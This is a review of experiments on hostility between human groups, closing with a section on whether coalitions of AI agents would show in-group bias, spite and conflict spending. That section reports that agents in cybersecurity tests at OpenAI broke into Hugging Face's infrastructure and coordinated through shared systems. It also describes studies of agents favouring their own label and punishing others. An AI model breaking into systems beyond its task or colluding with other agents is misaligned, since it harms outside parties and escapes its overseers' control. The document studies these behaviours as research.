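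Rivalry did matter in an experiment with two opposing political groups, the Reds and the Yellows. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* reports that members of both groups gave less to their opponents than to neutral people, whereas people in artificial groups favoured insiders but did not discriminate against outsiders. The experiment let participants choose how much to give, which may have revealed differences that the Ethiopian game could not.

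In 2025, Böhm and colleagues reported that Nyangatom men living near a hostile border were no more parochial than those living further inland. Böhm, Fleiß and Rybnicek (2021), in *On the Stability of Social Preferences in Inter-Group Conflict*, measured the same people's preferences before and after Austria's bitter 2016 presidential election. The preferences were largely stable, although three months later people distinguished somewhat less between supporters of their own candidate and others. An election is a much milder conflict than a war, but following the same people over time avoids the problem of selective survival and migration.

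### How hostility spreads among classmates

Hostility may also stay hidden until someone else acts on it. *Social contagion of ethnic hostility* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 327 adolescents from the majority population in eastern Slovakia. The region had seen no systematic violent conflict involving Roma since the Second World War, but attacks on them had become more frequent. In a money-burning game, each player had €2 and could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of a stranger's money. A list of 20 typical names signalled whether the stranger was Roma or from the majority.

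Three classmates chose one after another in random order, and each could see what the others chose. The table shows how often the second student destroyed money.

| What the first student did | Stranger from the majority | Roma stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Left the money alone | 23% | 19% |
| Destroyed money | 51% | 77% |

Students who decided first treated Roma and majority strangers about the same. Students who had seen classmates make only destructive choices destroyed Roma strangers' money much more often than those who decided first, but destroyed majority strangers' money about as often. Seeing one peaceful and one destructive choice did not produce discrimination. The extra harm to Roma is outgroup spite under the material definition.

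Destroying money cost very little, and students may have worried about what their classmates would think if they refused to join in. They also suspected Roma strangers of being more hostile, and those strangers could destroy their money too. Suspicion alone does not explain the results, because students who decided first did not discriminate.

In a second study, 204 other adolescents rated how acceptable it was to destroy the money. They earned more if they matched the most common rating at their school. If a classmate had already destroyed money, they were more likely to call doing the same acceptable, by 11 percentage points when the victim was a Roma stranger and by 5 points when the stranger was from the majority. The difference between these increases was not significant, though it was on some other measures. Changing norms may have contributed to the spread of hostility, but the shift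 in ratings was small compared with the jump in actual destruction from 19% to 77%.

In the scapegoating experiment too, students singled out Roma only after someone else had done harm. In most of the games with war survivors, people decided without seeing what others did, so these games could have missed hostility that appears only when someone else attacks first.

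## What reduces harm between groups

Hostility to outsiders can depend on what people have just experienced, as it did among the Slovak students. Researchers have tried to reduce this hostility by changing people's motives, their beliefs about one another, the money at stake and the boundaries between groups. A remedy for one cause may not work on another. For example, taking away the outgroup's ability to attack calms people who attack out of fear, but it makes attacking safer for people who want to do harm.

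### A chance to help outsiders first

In *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, Weisel (2015) tested whether people harm outsiders less if they have first had a chance to help them. The 144 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem sat in separate cubicles and belonged to groups with names such as "circles" and "triangles". Each student played two games with ten tokens. One was the maximising-difference game, which had an ingroup pool and a harm pool. The other replaced the harm pool with a shared pool that benefited both groups. Within each game, contributing to either pool cost the same. Half the students started with each game. They did not learn other people's choices between the games, and a coin toss at the end decided which game counted for pay.

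Students who played the helping game before the harmful one put fewer tokens in the harm pool (p = 0.002) and more in the ingroup pool (p = 0.029). Playing the harmful game first did not make students less willing to help. Weisel measured how much students cared about their own group on a scale from 1 to 7, and the effect of playing the helping game first was largest among those who cared most. The table shows the statistical model's predictions of how many of their ten tokens students would put in the harm pool.

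| Concern for one's own group | Harmful game first | Helping game first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Loyalty to the group was associated with harm to outsiders only when students saw the harmful option first. This order effect came from the 79 students who generally preferred cooperative divisions of money. Selfish students did not show it.

Weisel suggests that students learned from the first game which choices were available. In the helping game, the most hostile choice was to help only insiders. The same choice was available in the harmful game, so students who had wanted to disadvantage outsiders may have repeated it. If so, playing the helping game first led students to express their hostility more mildly but did not remove it. The students' motives do seem to have been fairly stable, since those who used the harm pool in the harmful game tended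 to leave outsiders out in the helping game, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.72 depending on which game came first.

Practice may also have contributed, because no students played an unrelated game before the harmful one. It is unclear whether the effect would occur between real enemies. Most of Weisel and Böhm's football fans left their derby rivals out when they had the same chance to help.

Weisel recommends that groups in potential conflict first meet in a positive setting, such as a student exchange. But the students in this experiment never met an outsider, and they played the second game soon after the first. The results show that the effect can carry over to a different game, but they don't show whether it lasts.

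### Talking within a group

Talking before a contest can change what players expect of one another, even though they can usually break any promise they make. The effect depends on who talks to whom.

*Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2015) reports on contests between groups of three at Purdue University. Each member of the winning group received 60 francs, an experimental currency. A group's strength was the smallest contribution by any of its members, and its chance of winning depended on its share of the total strength, as in a Tullock contest. Anyone who contributed more than their group's minimum wasted the difference.

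Under this rule, selfish players can settle on any equal contribution between 0 and 15 francs each. Lower amounts are better for everyone, and one member can stop a group from escalating by contributing less.

In some versions, members of one or both groups could chat with their teammates for a minute before each of 30 rounds. The table shows the average contribution and the expected gain, which is a member's expected winnings minus the contribution.

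| Who could chat with teammates | Contribution per person | Expected gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 11.18 | 18.82 |
| Only one's own group | 13.99 | 22.71 |
| Only the opposing group | 11.30 | 12.01 |
| Both groups | 20.13 | 9.87 |

When both groups could chat, their members gained about half as much as when neither could. When only one group could chat, it did not do significantly better than groups in contests without chat, but its opponents did significantly worse.

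Chatting helped members match one another's contributions, so they wasted less within the group. But it also led them to contribute more than 15 francs, the most that two selfish groups acting as single players would spend. Independent readers found encouragement to compete harder in 17% to 38% of the chats, depending on the version, and people in those chats tended to contribute more. Some players looked down on their opponents, who couldn't chat. One wrote, "i bet we'd be dumb like them if we couldn't talk". Such contempt isn't necessarily spite, and a wish to win could explain the high contributions equally well.

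People wanted to chat even though it cost them money. In another version, 72 students played ten rounds without chat and then voted on whether to have it for the next ten. A group could chat only if all its members voted for it. In the first vote 65 students were in favour, and in a second vote before the last ten rounds, 68 were. Only one of the 17 groups that had chatted gave it up. That group had raised its contributions from about 9 francs to 27.8 and outspent its opponents, but won only 40% of the time.

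In theory, a selfish group does at least as well with chat as without it, whatever its opponents do. But in the experiment, silent groups gained slightly more than groups that chatted when their opponents could chat, though this difference could be due to chance. Cason and colleagues suggest that people may also value conversation for its own sake or because it makes them feel part of a group.

### Talking across groups

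*Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012) used the same kind of contest and found that communication between opposing groups had the opposite effect, making competition less destructive and raising payoffs.

Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, found a similar contrast in a repeated contest. Groups spent more when members could talk only among themselves than when nobody could talk, and less when everyone could talk openly within and between groups. Groups that could talk to each other avoided conflict by taking turns to win.

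Groups in the Nottingham contest, where each winner received 1,000 tokens, could have earned more by taking turns winning. If one group buys a single ticket and the other buys none, the first group is certain to win. If the groups alternated in this way, each player would gain about 500 tokens per round on average. Selfish players in equilibrium would gain about 438, and players who spent as much as the Nottingham groups did would gain about 240.

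An agreement to take turns winning is easy to break. When it is one group's turn to win, a single member of the other group could buy 31 tickets against its one ticket and have a 97% chance of taking the prize. Each group must therefore trust the other or fear that cheating will end the arrangement. A strongly spiteful group would refuse to take turns, because taking turns saves its opponents as much money as it saves the group. Turn-taking succeeded in that experiment, which is evidence that strong spite did not drive the spending.

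Talk between a few representatives reduces harm less reliably. In some versions of Heine and Riedl's experiment, the two groups' leaders could chat for 45 seconds before each round. When the winners shared the prize equally, groups whose leaders could chat spent less than groups whose leaders could not (p = 0.028), and their spending fell over the 15 rounds. But they did not spend significantly less than groups without leaders, so the chat may only have offset the extra spending that leaders encouraged.

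When leaders received the whole prize and decided how to divide it, the chat did not reduce spending. These leaders could keep up to 1,920 tokens after a win instead of 480, so they had more to gain from breaking an agreement. In practice, about 60% of the shares they gave to followers were equal or nearly equal. They also spent more themselves after the other group had spent more, which leaders in the other versions did not do to a significant degree. With only nine pairs of groups in each version, it is hard to say whether the chat failed to reduce spending because leaders could keep more or because they responded to the other group's spending.

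### Dividing the prize and suggesting a low amount

Changing the rules for dividing a prize might reduce spending even if people's feelings stay the same. Kiss and colleagues showed that groups spend less when heavy spenders receive a smaller share of their own group's winnings. Another option is to divide the prize between the two groups, so that neither loses everything.

Sylwestrzak (2025), in *Overbidding in contests*, tested this in an online experiment with 222 people recruited by the University of Warsaw. Groups of three competed for 3,000 tokens in each of 20 rounds, and each member had 1,000 tokens to spend. In one version, a lottery gave the whole prize to one group, and each group's chance of winning equaled its share of the total spending. In the other, the groups divided the prize in proportion to what they had spent. Selfish players who are indifferent to risk should spend 250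 tokens per group under either rule.

Sylwestrzak also tested a nudge, which changes how options are presented without changing the options themselves. For some participants, the box where they entered their spending already contained the number 1, which they could accept or replace. The table shows average spending per group.

| How the groups divided the prize | Empty box | Box containing 1 |
|---|---|---|
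| Winner took everything | 1,371 | 1,681 |
| In proportion to spending | 1,466 | 1,176 |

Dividing the prize did not reduce spending on its own. The nudge reduced spending by about 20% when groups divided the prize, but raised it by about 23% when the winner took everything. In that case, the two groups together spent about 3,360 tokens competing for a prize of 3,000.

Few people in either contest accepted the suggested amount. Spending rose in the winner-take-all contest largely because people spent all their tokens more often, in 23% of decisions rather than 7%. Sylwestrzak suggests that the low number may have served as a guide when groups divided the prize, but made people want to outdo it when only one group could win. Sylwestrzak proposed this explanation after seeing the results, having expected the nudge to reduce spending in both contests.

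Chance is another possible explanation. Different people took part in each version, and 14 people who always spent everything would be enough to produce the 23%. The statistical tests also seem to treat every round as a separate observation, although the same groups played all 20 rounds. This can make chance differences between groups look significant. The experiment gives good reason not to assume that a nudge is harmless, but it is weaker evidence about when a nudge will backfire.

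### A good that both groups share

A shared project could make outsiders' cooperation as valuable as insiders'. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* reports an experiment with such a project, involving 120 students at Kansai University in Japan. Each set of six had two local groups of three. In every round, each student divided 40 points among a private account, a local account and a global account. A point in the local account paid two-thirds of a point to each of the three group members, and a point in the global account paid half a point to each of the six students. A point in the local account therefore returned more to the contributor, but a point in the global account produced more in total (3 points instead of 2).

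Some students also received 20 points per round that they could keep or spend on punishing any of the other five. Each point spent took three points from the person punished, which is the usual rate. The table shows how students divided their 40 points.

| Account | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 52.6% | 25.2% |
| Local | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Global | 21.0% | 43.8% |

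Students spent an average of 0.59 points per round on punishing each insider and 0.49 on punishing each outsider, and the difference was not significant. They mainly punished people who gave little to the global account. Punishing insiders for this resembles ingroup policing because the account also benefited outsiders, but the punishers benefited from it too.

At the average contributions, students who could punish each other earned about 20 points more per round from the three accounts than students who could not. Punishing and being punished cost them about 11 points, and their net earnings were not significantly higher. Some groups also moved towards local instead of global cooperation. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* notes that an earlier experiment by Otten and colleagues found no benefit from punishment unless participants had already played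 an ordinary public goods game. Otten and colleagues attributed this to disagreement about which account people ought to support.

All the students in the Japanese experiment had a shared good, so the experiment does not show that the shared good made punishment fairer. A common account did not remove the bias in Molenmaker and colleagues' mixed groups. Beekman and colleagues found that a history of conflict can weaken the appeal of a shared good.

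### Effects on destruction itself

Weisel measured harm directly, but the harm cost nothing extra and came with a benefit to insiders. The contest experiments measured spending that could win a prize, so lower spending leaves groups better off but does not show that they have become less hostile. The shared-good experiment measured cooperation and punishment, and most of the punishment had an obvious purpose.

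None of these remedies has therefore been tested in a money-burning game, which would be a harder test. The closest evidence is that Slovak students showed restraint when their group could see their choices or had to decide jointly, but their victims did not belong to a rival group. Where members of a group share a hatred, making choices visible could even encourage harm, as it did among the Slovak classmates matched with Roma strangers.

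There is also little evidence that the benefits last after a remedy ends. The contest experiments did not test whether groups that had talked to their opponents would stay peaceful once they could no longer talk, or whether Sylwestrzak's participants would keep spending less without the suggested amount. A stronger test would let groups talk or share a project, then give their members a chance to destroy one another's money weeks later.

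## Would coalitions of AI agents inherit these patterns?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, trained on large amounts of human text, chooses what to do. Agents can form groups that nobody planned. In July 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had separate assignments but used shared infrastructure as a message board, divided the work and adopted one another's goals. The incident shows that agents can act as a coalition, but not that they would treat outsiders as human groups do.

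AI agents could acquire human patterns of hostility in two ways. Models may learn favouritism, loyalty and anger from human text. Other behaviour follows from incentives, so any agent with the same goal in the same game would act the same way, whatever text it was trained on. Developers may be able to train away habits learned from text, but more capable agents may only get better at behaviour that follows from incentives.

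### Favouring agents with the same label

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* that prompts built around pronouns such as "we" and "they" led language models to write text that expressed solidarity with the ingroup and disparaged the outgroup.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether agents also act on such a bias. They put 64 agents into two minimal groups and had each agent choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others, where more for one recipient meant less for the other. When one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider, the agents favoured the insider in all three versions of the task, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. The bias vanished when the researchers described the other group as entirely human.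 Wang and colleagues think models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which holds back an underlying group bias.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, usually in societies of eight agents with two arbitrary group names. In one version of the task, an agent divided ten points between an insider and an outsider. In the other, it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's. The task did not test whether agents would give up points to punish anyone, which matters because a label has much less effect when agents must give something up to favour their group.

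Chen also gave agents invented records of ten earlier rounds. In some, each group favoured itself, in others everyone divided points equally, and in others the agent's own group favoured the outsiders. The table shows results for six of the models. The last three columns come from the version in which agents could keep points.

| Model | Effect of a label when giving is free | Effect of a label when giving is costly | Favouritism after seeing groups favour themselves | After seeing equal splits | After seeing own group favour outsiders |
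|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no fixed attachment to the group. They favoured outsiders when their teammates had done so, which a fixed attachment would not explain. Most of the stronger models also gave more weight to an individual's record than to group membership, giving more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider.

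Labels can also divide agents that are supposed to work together. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. The agents had to elect a leader in one game and agree on which agents to remove in another. They all succeeded or failed together, and none gained by supporting its own family.

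The researchers looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and scored how closely these clusters matched the model families. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 without family labels, and between 0.24 and 0.76 when agents could see one another's families.

Models from the same family might cluster because they think or write alike, so Del Giudice and colleagues also shuffled the labels. An agent running on Qwen, for example, might see itself described as Gemma. The clusters followed the false labels (scores of 0.18 to 0.69) much more closely than the true families (0.03 to 0.29). Colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also divided the agents, so the reputations of the model families cannot fully explain the clusters.

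In these two games, groups with visible labels used on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that a model produces), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. This is good evidence that a label can split a group, but not that agents dislike outsiders. The agents had to agree on a name with little other information to guide them, so they may have used a shared label as a convenient basis for agreement. Whichever explanation is right, hiding the labels removed the problem.

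### Loyalty and team rewards

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether competition between groups makes agents more cooperative. Six agents, all running on the same model, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in three kinds of tournament. The first had no teams. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other. In the third, agents played both teammates and members of the other team. The table shows how often they cooperated.

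| Model | No teams | Opponents only | Teammates and opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperation was highest in the third tournament, mainly because agents cooperated with their teammates. This resembles the human pattern of loyalty under competition, but an agent could cooperate with teammates just by following its instructions, which in that tournament were to aim for the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. Two players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player nothing. Cooperating with a teammate therefore raised the team's total from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperated, and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defected.

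Team rewards would also make agents spend more on conflict, even without spite. An agent rewarded for its group's total earnings would act like a fully loyal member. In the contest that pays each winner 1,000 tokens, each group of four such agents would spend 1,000 tokens in equilibrium instead of 250.

Developers may have good reason to choose such rewards. If only one group has them, the standard model predicts that it will spend 640 tokens to its opponents' 160 and win 80% of the time. The next table shows what an agent in one's own group would then earn on average, after its share of the spending.

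| Reward for one's own agents | Opponents with individual rewards | Opponents with team rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Individual earnings | 438 | 160 |
| Group's total earnings | 640 | 250 |

The developers are themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with team rewards whatever the other does, so both will choose them, and their agents will earn 250 tokens each instead of 438. Rewarding all eight agents for the combined earnings of both groups would remove the problem, because the agents would have no reason to spend more than the single token needed to claim the prize.

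These figures assume that the agents find the equilibrium, but there is little evidence on whether they would. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, found no published study comparing language models with people in Tullock contests. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate in two other competitive settings, a market game and a game about sharing network resources, when the prompts covered several rounds and did not present one side's gain as the other's loss.

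Without team rewards, loyalty may be weak. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, become free riders in public goods games. In Chen's study, at least 92% of agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave up three of their ten points to leave their group after two teammates had targeted them for five rounds while the rest went along with it.

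### Policing teammates

Punishment inside a human group can amplify a conflict by making members contribute to the fight. AI agents would amplify conflict this way only if they were willing to give up some of their own resources to punish members who held back.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested both conditions in a four-player public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, the usual rate. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the agents, it lowered contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens.

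The agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, those who contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors. People who punish high contributors are often taking revenge, but these agents hardly responded to being punished. The pattern changed with the wording of the prompt, and the software counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment. Newer models may not punish as badly.

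Agents also seem reluctant to set up peer punishment. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on in discussion with rules produced by an evolutionary process. In 30 runs of discussion, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They preferred penalties administered by the simulation or an overseer. Some of the evolved rules did include peer punishment, so selecting rules for their results may produce it even if agents would not suggest it.

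Developers can also tell agents to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed the punishment strategies the researchers assigned them, and high enough penalties led the whole population to cooperate. The owner of a coalition may not need to tell agents to punish, since it can replace an agent that does too little.

Agents seem more willing to impose milder sanctions. When a member of their group cheated, nearly all agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models Chen tested gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheat. All of the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so, but only 12% of the Sonnet 5.5 agents and none of the Opus 5.5 agents did. If the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share of agents giving up a point fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. These agents would probably enforce whatever their group approved of, which could include fighting.

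Chen found no black sheep effect. Several models gave cheating insiders between 1 and 4.3 points more than cheating outsiders. This shows leniency in dividing points, but agents might behave differently if they could pay to reduce a cheater's earnings.

### Fear of attack

An agent can strike first without feeling fear, because in the pre-emption game even a slight suspicion gives a selfish player reason to attack. Human text may shape what agents expect of a rival, and so how readily they suspect it.

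Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied threat in a simulated town of 25 agents split into two minimal groups. They repeatedly inserted statements into the agents' perception and memory, such as "you strongly feel physically threatened by the other group." Agents with such beliefs committed more hostile acts over three simulated days. Threats to their values and traditions had a weaker effect. Agents were less hostile after friendly contact with the other group, but the researchers did not control when that contact happened.

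Abdurahman and colleagues also identified patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to threat and hostility. Strengthening the hostility pattern raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, and strengthening the threat patterns raised it slightly. This suggests that the model has learned a link between threat and aggression. But the inserted statements described feeling threatened, and an agent that reads them may act out the part. The agents also lacked the incentive to strike first that players of the pre-emption game have.

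A common enemy did not reliably unite Chen's agents. When another group excluded, blamed and robbed theirs, favouritism rose on some models and fell on others. When a neutral third group was available, every agent on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra paid to leave its group, and most of those who left joined the neutral one. De Dreu and Gross's claim that a shared threat unites defenders almost automatically does not seem to hold for agents that can move to a neutral group.

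### Diffused responsibility

The Slovak students did more harm when they could hide in a group. AI agents might learn to do the same from human text, but none of the experiments described here tests this. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can divide up a harmful job, but not that sharing the blame made each agent more willing to take part.

Incentives could produce something similar if developers penalised harm by a group without tracing who did it. Suppose a harmful act earns an agent 2 points but brings its group a 3-point penalty. An agent acting alone would lose a point, but one that split the penalty equally with two others would gain a point. The incentive would disappear if each member bore the full penalty, or if the operator checked the records and gave the full penalty to the agent responsible. Agents usually leave more complete records than people do, which makes tracing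 easier if someone reads them.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated agents' rate of costly third-party punishment fell by 16 percentage points when their decisions were private, presumably because punishing in public can earn trust. This result does not show whether privacy would increase unprovoked harm.

### Anger and third-party punishment

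Language models readily punish unfairness when they play the observer. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. A dictator divided 30 points, and an observer with 10 points could spend up to 9 of them to reduce the dictator's earnings, to as low as zero.

All four models punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as the split became more unequal. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models were less sensitive to cost, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more.

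The models reported more negative emotion after unfair splits, and asking for these reports made them punish more. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. The reports might instead have led the models to imitate an angry person. The difference may not matter much for predicting what a coalition would do, since the punishment is the same.

*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also found that DeepSeek-V3 punished unfairness almost regardless of cost, but that Qwen 2.5 rarely punished it. Neither study varied group membership, so we do not know whether angry agents would punish outsiders more harshly.

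The closest parallel to money burning is an exchange in *neuralFOMO* (2025). An agent running on Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. This fits the material definition of spite, but it is one example, it followed a provocation, and the opponent did not belong to a rival group.

### Differences between models

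Training can change social behaviour a great deal, so it is risky to generalise from one model to another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. The models were similarly competitive, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

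The fair treatment of humans in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that training for helpfulness may suppress hostility. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but hardly copied favouritism toward its own. However, developers could unintentionally weaken this restraint, for example by training agents to win.

Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they might treat one another as a single group whatever labels they carry. Del Giudice and colleagues' experiment counts against that idea, because when the labels were shuffled, agents followed the label they saw more than the model they shared. Shared weights also mean that a bias in one copy is likely to be present in all of them.

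The number of biased agents can change how a whole population behaves. Caticha and colleagues simulated populations of 100 simple learning agents, some of which were more receptive to messages from their own group. The population split into camps that either followed the group labels or were unrelated to them, depending on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it. Tests of single agents could reveal the bias but not which kind of split would result. The agents were not language models, though a language model changed its opinions and trust in roughly the way the simulation assumes.

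The wording of prompts adds more uncertainty. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the effect of shared history disappeared for GPT-4.1 mini, but the nine stronger models showed a sizeable effect under all four wordings. A result that depends on one wording is weak evidence of what agents would do in ordinary use.

### Experiments that could decide

None of these experiments tested money burning between groups of agents. Researchers could adapt the human experiments to test each cause separately.

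| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Money burning against insiders, outsiders and unaffiliated agents, with random labels | Agents burn more of the outsiders' points than of the unaffiliated agents' |
| Loyalty | A group contest with individual rewards, against either live or recorded teammates | Agents spend more when live teammates can benefit |
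| Enforcement | A group contest with and without punishment between teammates | Agents punish low spenders, and spending rises |
| Fear | A pre-emptive strike game in which the opponent sometimes cannot attack | Agents strike less when they know they are safe |
| Diffused responsibility | Money burning by one agent alone, or by one of three whose choice may count | Agents burn more when nobody can tell whose choice counted |
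| Anger | Third-party punishment with offenders from each group, with and without reports of emotion | Reporting emotion increases punishment of outsiders more than of insiders |

Researchers could run each test on the same model before and after training it with team rewards, to separate habits learned from text from the effects of incentives. Bias present before the team rewards would probably have come from text or other earlier training. If bias appeared only after the team rewards, and disappeared when researchers rewarded agents for both groups' earnings, the incentives would be the more likely cause.
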